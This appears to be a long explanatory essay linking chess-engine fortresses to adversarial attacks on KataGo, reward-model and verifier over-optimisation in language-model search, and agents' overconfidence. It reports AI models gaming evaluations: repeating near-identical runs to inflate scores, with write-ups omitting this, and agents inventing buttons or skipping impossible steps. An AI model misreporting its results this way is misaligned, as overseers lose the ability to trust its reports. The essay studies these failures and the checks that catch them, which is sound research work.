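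David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesizes that when a group forms a loop, the network counts the same liberties several times and therefore rates the group as very safe. To judge a group, the network has to pass information along the group's stones from one layer to the next. In a loop, the information can return to its starting point undetected. KataGo already receives liberty counts as an input, but this evidently does not prevent the error.

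Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by as little as the colour of one stone, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. The change hardly affected the score and left the liberties and best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo valued the two positions very differently.

They also compared the network's internal activity in each pair. The network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the loop was broken. The same channels changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on loops. When both positions in a pair already had a broken loop, these channels showed no unusual difference.

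This fits Wu's hypothesis but does not confirm it, because a network could detect loops and still misjudge them for another reason. The fault may also begin before layer 26, since the version trained on loops already differed noticeably from the others around layer 21. A stronger test would be to alter the channels directly and check whether the value changes. Wang and colleagues suggested such interventions as future work.

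Other Go programs make the same mistake. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. A second program used to check KataGo's value may therefore overrate the same loop and miss the error.

### Adding loops to KataGo's training

Wu began fixing KataGo in December 2022. He chose positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding variations by hand, such as the same loop with a different number of liberties. About 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions, compared with half when DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess puzzles.

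By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the repaired KataGo network, even though KataGo used only 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against this network. It then won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations and 17.5 percent when it used 100,000, still by capturing loops. Adapting to the repaired network lowered the adversary's win rate against the unrepaired one from 97 to 56 percent.

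Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed the repair until May 2024 and tested two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each:

| Defended program | New attack | 512 simulations | 4,096 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Loop | – | 65% | 27% |
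| KataGo with more added positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop with many stones open to capture | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop after several opening passes | 91% | 5% | – |
| Program with a transformer network | Loop | – | – | 78% |

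In the gift attack, which does not use a loop, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from the loop attack on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the loop attack's success rate had dropped from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack no longer won. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May network, using less than 1 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary built larger, oblong loops and won more than half its games even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

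### Nine rounds and a different network

Adding positions by hand is slow, so Tseng and colleagues automated their second defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat the current adversary in more than 95 percent of games at 256 simulations. But the next adversary could usually win again, at least against a small search, by changing the loop's size or position, or the stones inside it.

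To a human these variations are nearly the same, and even an amateur can defend against them almost every time, but KataGo had to learn them one by one. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so finding them limited the number of rounds.

The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker. With both sides at 4,096 simulations, the original version won 66 percent of its games against the defended one, a gap of about 115 Elo. A developer who judged the defence only by ordinary games would reject it, much as fortress patches that slow Stockfish down tend to fail on Fishtest.

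The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, because Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging groups that fails when the groups are large. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network first used for images. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary still won 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536.

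Convolution is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which may hide an error that both sides share. Stockfish's test games may hide errors about fortresses in the same way. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

Before these tests, a commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that extra training could fix, or so many errors that people would always find a new attack. The results are closer to the second, although most of the reliable attacks belong to a single family. KataGo seems to learn particular kinds of loop without learning the general idea that a loop can run out of liberties.

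### KataGo's newer networks

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo released the first of a larger series of networks that month, but they left it out because they would have had to adapt their software to use it. KataGo's training site announced further strong networks in March and April 2026, and by mid-2026 the April network had the highest reliable rating.

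The March network was trained mostly on KataGo's public training data, which includes games that start from loops, so it may handle the known attacks well. Its rating doesn't show whether it does, because KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, which weren't trained to exploit each other. The ratings also came from such games in 2022, when KataGo was already far stronger than any human but lost almost every game to the adversary. The win rates above therefore don't show how easy the 2026 networks are to exploit.

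### Searching for errors with a trained opponent

Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these errors before. Loops are rare in normal play, but the adversary produces them in almost every game. In each of ten games that it lost, it had built a loop or was one stone short of completing one.

Suppose a misjudged loop decides one ordinary game in 10,000 (an invented figure) and 97 percent of games against the adversary. By the earlier formula for an opponent who steers towards fortresses, the adversary multiplies the odds of such a game by about 320,000, compared with 100 in the invented chess example. A calibration test on KataGo's own games would have shown almost no sign of the error, as with Stockfish's win probabilities.

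Chess engines mostly reach fortresses by chance, although Nakamura and a few others have steered them there on purpose. Someone could train an adversary to do the same against Leela, since the method needs only a copy of the network to play against. The adversary would gain less than in Go, because a fortress only turns a loss into a draw, and the adversary would have to hold it until the rules ended the game. Each success in these Go games turned a loss into a win, since White's compensation for moving second included half a point, which ruled out draws.

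A trained opponent can show that an error exists, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Two of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round KataGo stopped improving and won only 4 and 5 percent of games at 4,096 simulations. But the adversary from the ninth round won 42 percent of games against the same network at 65,536 simulations, so the low win rates of the other two did not show that the defence works when KataGo searches enough. An adversary's progress in training is also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues' original adversary improved little for the equivalent of several hundred days on one graphics processor, then abruptly found a loop that worked against deep search.

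## Language models that search under a learned verifier

Researchers found KataGo's errors by training an opponent to look for them. A language model can run into similar errors without an opponent when it searches for answers that another model, the verifier, scores highly. The verifier plays roughly the same role as a chess engine's static evaluation. If the verifier overrates some wrong answers, a longer search is more likely to find one.

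### Generator, verifier and search

Language models solve many problems only some of the time, so it helps to generate several answers and choose among them. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* complete answers and the program keeps the one the verifier scores highest. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps for each partial answer, the verifier scores the results, and the program continues with only the best few. Tree search also keeps weaker branches so it can return to them, much as MCTS does.

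Verifiers differ in what they learn to predict. A reward model usually learns which of two answers people prefer, while a step verifier estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. An outcome verifier estimates whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, so it is the most similar to a value network.

The comparison with chess has limits. A chess program can list every legal move, whereas a language model samples only a few of an enormous number of possible steps, and possibly none of those sampled is valid. Alpha-beta search also assumes that the opponent picks the best reply, which can expose a move the evaluation overrates. Search under a verifier lacks this check because it has no opponent and always chooses the option with the highest score.

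Most tasks also lack anything like the fifty-move rule, which ends a fruitless line and gives it an exact value. Developers instead set limits that save time but don't provide a value for the abandoned line. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops a solution after 50 steps. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) gives an agent for long research questions a fixed number of interactions and lets it clear its context and start a new line of search.

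A search can therefore keep adding steps without making progress, much as a chess engine shuffles its pieces in a fortress. Fadeeva and colleagues describe solutions that restate the problem or list its constraints without getting closer to an answer. Each step is correct, so a step verifier may score it highly.

### Over-optimising a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a program optimizes a learned score too far. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" scores. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments of pairs of answers. When a smaller model chose the best of *n* answers, the true score of the chosen answer first rose with *n* and later fell, while the smaller model's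 score for it kept rising.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score followed

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that value, or four times the divergence. If the best *n* were 10, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 740 samples. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

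Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true score and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In their theoretical model, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, more search cannot raise this limit. With pM at 1,000 the limit is 3.9σ, and ten times as much data raises it only to 4.5σ. In the experiments, the highest true score grew in line with the square root of ln M as the data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In both studies the true score came from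 another model, so neither measures what people would have thought of the answers.

### A verifier that accepts 5 percent of wrong answers

Some verifiers only accept or reject an answer, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 time in 100, and its verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right answers and about 495 of the wrong ones, so only about 17 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

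If the program returns the first answer the verifier accepts, a larger budget has this effect:

| Maximum samples | At least one right answer among the samples | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 38.1% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% | 83.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.0% |

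The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-b}{a},$$

where *p* is the model's success rate, *a* is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and *b* is the share of right answers it rejects. Here they are 1/99 × 20, or about 1 to 5. The number of samples does not appear in the formula. To make 90 percent of accepted answers right, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.11 percent of wrong answers.

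*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that false acceptances impose this kind of ceiling, whereas false rejections alone only slow the search. When a verifier makes both errors, false rejections lower the ceiling too. If the verifier in the example also rejected half the right answers, only 9 percent of accepted answers would be right.

The ceiling matters most for hard problems. When the model solves a problem half the time, 95 percent of the answers the same verifier accepts are right, but such a problem hardly requires search.

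*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The models wrote programs until one passed the original tests, and a much larger set of tests was then used to check whether it was correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

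Each model generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. Among the programs that passed, the share that were wrong was larger for weaker models. For some of these models, the share was so large that they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, even with unlimited attempts.

The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of being right. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in one HumanEval test. Models solve easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more often wrong. This effect was much weaker for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could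 not explain why.

### Larger budgets in mathematics and reasoning

Beam search can also throw away the right solution before it is finished. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared it with sampling complete solutions, using two models with 7 billion parameters on school-level problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. With one solution per problem, beam search under a step verifier was more than 20 percentage points ahead on GSM8K. Plain sampling had overtaken it at 16 solutions per problem and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook beam search under an outcome verifier at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

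These figures count a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right, so they show that the verifier discarded useful work but not which method would return the right solution. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches under the outcome verifier, some partial solutions could still have led to the right answer, but at some step the verifier ranked all of them too low to keep. The gap was larger on problems harder than those in the training data.

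In best-of-n sampling, accuracy can fall as the number of sampled answers grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a general reward model chose among them. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

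Fadeeva and colleagues' results from November 2026 show that the verifier's training affects how beam search scales. Their step verifier was trained on problems like those in MATH, and on such problems beam search remained competitive as the budget grew. On the harder OlympiadBench, beam search began to get worse at about five partial solutions with five proposed steps for each. On science questions, the decline began at about three partial solutions with three proposed steps for each.

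In the main test, on five problem sets, beam search under the step verifier averaged 46.0 percent accuracy, while a single unguided answer averaged 47.9 percent. The search used about 160 times as much computation, by the paper's estimate on MATH. A majority vote over the search's final candidates raised the average to 57.0 percent, which shows that many right answers were still among them.

Most of these experiments used small models. They show that more search can reduce accuracy, but not how many samples it would take before accuracy fell with the strongest models and verifiers of 2026.

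### Preserving an error and selecting for one

In a fortress, deeper search does not correct the error in the value estimate because all continuations share it. Similarly, a verifier that scored every candidate too high by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged. If it overrates some candidates more than others, however, choosing the highest score favours candidates with large errors, and a larger search produces more of them.

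Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a simple case with one right candidate among *n*. The right candidate is better than the others by Δ, and each score contains random noise of typical size σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This excess reaches Δ when the number of candidates is about

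$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice the noise and about 91 if Δ is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

They tested two ways of scoring with the same models and questions. One gave higher scores to text that the model assigned high probability, and the other used a trained verifier to score each step. The widest search considered 16 candidates at each step. With the first score, it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, and made almost no difference for a third. With the trained verifier, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

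In the model the formula describes, the highest-scoring candidate is still at least as likely to be right as one chosen at random, so the formula does not quite mark the point where search becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues also show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the score. True quality declines only if the verifier makes other kinds of errors, such as greatly overrating some rare answers.

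A small invented example produces the whole rise and fall. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are right, and 0.1 percent are wrong in a way that makes the verifier score them above every right answer. All other wrong answers score lower than the right ones. Best-of-n then returns a right answer with probability 0.999^n − 0.989^n:

| Samples | Right answer returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
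| 100 | 57.4% |
| 240 | 71.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Up to about 240 samples, sampling more mostly helps the search find right answers. Beyond that, the search increasingly finds the rare wrong ones, and eventually it returns almost only those. With the accept-or-reject verifier in the earlier example, accuracy levels off but does not fall, because a wrong answer it accepts cannot displace a right one it accepted first.

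Chess engines select for errors in the same way when they enter a fortress because its falsely high score exceeds the accurate score of another line. Once the game is inside the fortress, search preserves the error rather than selecting for it.

### Relying less on the highest score

One remedy is to sometimes keep lower-scoring candidates. Yu, Li and Wang chose partial solutions at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. At individual selection steps, this kept at least one workable solution 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often than always choosing the top-scoring ones.

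Fadeeva and colleagues apply the same idea to whole solutions. Their method accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. The second score helps the method avoid correct steps that don't lead to a solution. The method builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. It averaged 63.1 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for the best version of beam search and 56.2 percent for a vote among 25 unguided solutions. The unguided vote needed less than a sixth of the computation, so part of the gain over it comes from using more computation.

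Yu, Wu and Block instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 answers to choose from. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1 percent there with 512 answers, so using the reward model's score lowered accuracy.

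A system can also stop searching before the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting for a selection procedure, such as its number of samples. In the invented example, the best setting would be about 240 samples. This works only if new problems resemble the ones used to choose the setting.

### Better verifiers

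Many step verifiers accept too many wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues trace this partly to the verifiers' training data. In one widely used collection, 73 percent of the steps are correct but only 14 percent of the complete solutions are. The usual training method also judges each step separately. The researchers instead train the verifier to rank a right step above a wrong one after the same partial solution. Some of the wrong steps are taken from later in the solution, so they may be true but don't yet follow. On PRMBench, a test of step verifiers, this training reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69 to 47 percent.

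A verifier can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score, as ThinkPRM and GenPRM do in this comparison from the same paper. The last column is the factor by which accepting a step multiplies the odds that it is right:

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 49% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 26% | 2.0 |

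Reasoning seems to help, although GenPRM also rejects almost half the correct steps, and the models differ in other ways. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, compares the same judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning added 2.8 percentage points of accuracy for the weakest judge and only 0.4 for the strongest. Longer tasks were a bigger problem. Beyond 16 steps, one judge's false acceptance rate rose from 20 to 37 percent because it received only the last five screenshots, which could not confirm that the whole task was done.

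Combining several scores reduces random errors. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare two complete attempts at a task on a 20-point scale. It averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using only the most likely one. It also repeats the comparison and splits it into separate questions about the requirements, the output and signs of errors. In tests on agent tasks, making the comparison 16 times instead of once raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7 to 77.5 percent. Using three questions instead of one raised it from about 76 to 78.3 percent.

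This produced some of the strongest results of 2026 for choosing among agents' attempts:

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Chosen by the verifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38 percent of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 25 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to about three of the 89 tasks. These tests used only three to five attempts per task, so they don't show whether accuracy would eventually fall with more attempts.

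Repeating the check helps less each time because the verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on hard cases. Ensembles of separately trained reward models have a similar limit. Eisenstein and co-authors, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. In the example with 5 percent false acceptance, adding a second verifier with the same error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17 to 80 percent if the two verifiers' errors were independent. If the second verifier accepted half of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, the share would rise to only 29 percent.

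### Executable checks

The most reliable remedy is to replace the learned score with a check that a computer can run. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model can keep generating attempts without having a wrong one accepted. Stroebl and colleagues call this an oracle verifier and note that most fields have none. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

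Tests for computer programs are weaker because they cover only some inputs, as in the example of the function for positive numbers. Better tests reduce the rate at which wrong programs are accepted, but more attempts at passing the old tests do not. If a language model writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both.

For tasks without a formal check, a verifier can gather its own evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It uses tools to inspect the result, rather than judging only a record of what the agent did, and takes a majority vote over several inspections. Its accuracy improved more with repeated checks than that of the other methods tested. During these tests, the verifier could not write or delete files or change settings, because that could alter the evidence.

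## Agents that misjudge their own progress, and checks that could catch it

An agent has to estimate its progress to decide whether to continue, change course or ask a person for help. If the estimate is too high, the agent may keep working on a task it cannot finish, or hand over faulty work as complete. Coding tasks are convenient for measuring this error because running tests on the code shows whether the agent succeeded.

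### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software repairs. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run it. Depending on the test, it saw only the task, part of the attempt, or the finished code change, called a patch. In a variant of the last test, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

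| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every average estimate was too high. Across all models and methods, the estimate was at least 70 percent for 62 percent of failed attempts, but below 30 percent for only 11 percent of successful ones.

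The estimates also did little to separate good patches from bad ones. This is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Estimates for finished patches scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for the three models. Estimates made before the attempt scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the estimating agent had seen less. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, those differences could easily be chance, but the earlier estimates scored higher for all three models.

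Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent reviewing it. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45 percent, because the fix needed the exact name of a setting that the agent could not look up. After reading a reasonable-looking patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed.

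Someone who knew only each model's overall success rate would have made better forecasts than the models did. Giving every GPT task a 35 percent chance of success has an average squared error of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, while the best of GPT's own estimates had an error of 0.31. The corresponding errors are 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude.

### Reports that overstate the result

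Newer models also overstate what they have achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 made no real gain.

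Both write-ups implied success. When progress stalled, the models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

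A better estimate of success might not have prevented this. Both models recognised in their transcripts that the repeats would inflate their scores, so their reports were misleading even where their reasoning was accurate. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

In a separate Epoch test, a model appears to have misjudged its own results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from the group's own work. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Further analysis of the same data would not have corrected this, because the fault was in the setup.

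In a later round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Forecasts about the outside world

Language models can assign probabilities reasonably well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

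de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found AI agents statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench questions in July 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

These bots were built for forecasting, and they predict events they play no part in. Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents had only a prompt, and they judged work done by their own model. That could explain the difference, but so could the age of the models, since the coding study appeared in February 2026. Repeating the study with current models would help separate the two explanations.

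### Tasks that cannot be done

The nearest equivalent of a fortress for an agent is an infeasible task. If an agent has to make a payment but has no tool for making payments, more steps won't complete the task, however sensible each one looks. It should stop and report what is missing.

WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work in business software, includes impossible requests, such as filling in a form field that does not exist. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that some agents given these tasks invented buttons, some skipped the impossible step and submitted the form anyway, and some used the wrong part of the screen.

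OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, also includes some that are infeasible, but an overall score does not show how an agent handles them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on the newer OSWorld 2.0. An agent could get a similar score while attempting every infeasible task, if there were few of them.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured recognition directly, by making solvable tasks unsolvable. They started with tasks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools. Three strong models solved each task, and the researchers noted which tools appeared in every successful attempt. They then removed those tools, which produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. Here are five of them:

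| Model | Solvable tasks completed | Infeasible tasks continued | Infeasible tasks continued, τ-bench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

The first two columns average four datasets, the hardest of which was τ-bench, with its long customer-service conversations. How well a model did on solvable tasks did not predict how well it recognized infeasible ones. The smallest Qwen model completed nearly as many solvable tasks as the largest but kept working on far more of the infeasible ones. Models recognized infeasible tasks better when allowed to reason at length. Giving planning and execution to separate agents also helped, cutting the average rate of false continuation from 54.6 to 17.5 percent.

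Every model received an instruction to check whether the task was feasible, so an agent without that instruction might do worse. The models also judged feasibility before starting work, when they could compare the task with a list of tools. That is closer to a static evaluation than to noticing, 30 steps into a task, that nothing is working.

This check is the agent version of the altered chess positions that Steingrimsson used to test Leela, and the one that carries over most directly of the six checks taken from chess. Removing a tool doesn't always make a task infeasible, because a tool that three models all used may still have a substitute that none of them tried. Human reviewers confirmed that more than 94 percent of a sample of 283 tasks were infeasible. The rest may have been solvable, and such tasks could account for as much as a quarter of GPT-5.5's apparent errors. Some models also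 gave the right answer without the missing tool, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the datasets.

A model that refused every task would score perfectly on the infeasible ones, and none of the four measures that Cheng and colleagues define counts the solvable tasks a model wrongly refuses. In practice, wrong refusals could outnumber justified ones. If 50 of every 1,000 tasks are infeasible and an agent recognises them as often as GPT-5.5 did, it correctly stops on about 38. If it also stops on 5 percent of the 950 solvable tasks, it wrongly refuses about 48. A fairer test would present a solvable and an infeasible version of each task and give credit only if the agent attempts the first and stops on the second.

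### Estimated success against effort

Guid and Bratko looked for fortresses by checking whether an engine's score stopped rising with search depth. An agent can likewise give its estimate several times during a run. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates after 25, 50 and 75 percent of each run's steps:

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
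| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

The falling averages are themselves evidence of miscalibration. Write p_t for the estimate at stage t. If the estimates are calibrated at that stage, their average over all runs equals the overall success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=P(\text{success})\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

Estimates should therefore rise in runs that will succeed and fall in runs that will fail, while the overall average stays level. Instead, the averages for successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would have gone off in 97 percent of Claude's runs.

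Only Gemini's estimates became more informative during the run. Their AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though this is based on 22 successes. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, which is unknown until the run ends, so a live monitor would have to use fixed step counts or fixed amounts of time.

In the chess test, Guid and Bratko kept the position fixed while the engine searched more deeply, but in this experiment the agent's work changes between estimates. A closer equivalent would freeze the work at one point and request estimates after increasing amounts of investigation. The bug-finding prompt comes close, because it led the reviewing agent to take about 23 steps on each patch instead of 13. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on working and failing patches. Gemini's fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. For some models,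 a sharp drop under closer inspection may therefore be a weak sign that a patch is faulty, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Even with better estimates, the check would produce false alarms on tasks where progress shows only at the end. An agent looking for the cause of a rare crash may rule out one possibility after another while its chance of success seems unchanged, then find the fault in a single step. Rybka's flat score in the winning endgame of king and rook against king caused the same kind of false alarm.

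### Steps without a verified change

Stockfish reduces its score as the half-move clock rises. An equivalent clock for an agent would count the steps since an external check last confirmed a change, such as a test passing for the first time or a database record reaching the required value. The agent's own claim of progress would not reset the clock.

A simple model shows how quickly such a count becomes informative. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are infeasible, and each step on a feasible task has a 10 percent chance of producing a verified change. After k steps without one, the odds that the task is infeasible are

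$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\cdot\frac{1}{0.9^{k}}.$$

That is a probability of about 30 percent after 20 steps and 78 percent after 40. But if one feasible task in ten is slow, with a 1 percent chance of a verified change per step, the probability after 40 steps drops to about 40 percent, because many of the runs without a change are on slow tasks. Agents that have to read a large codebase or wait for a long calculation would set off this alarm most often.

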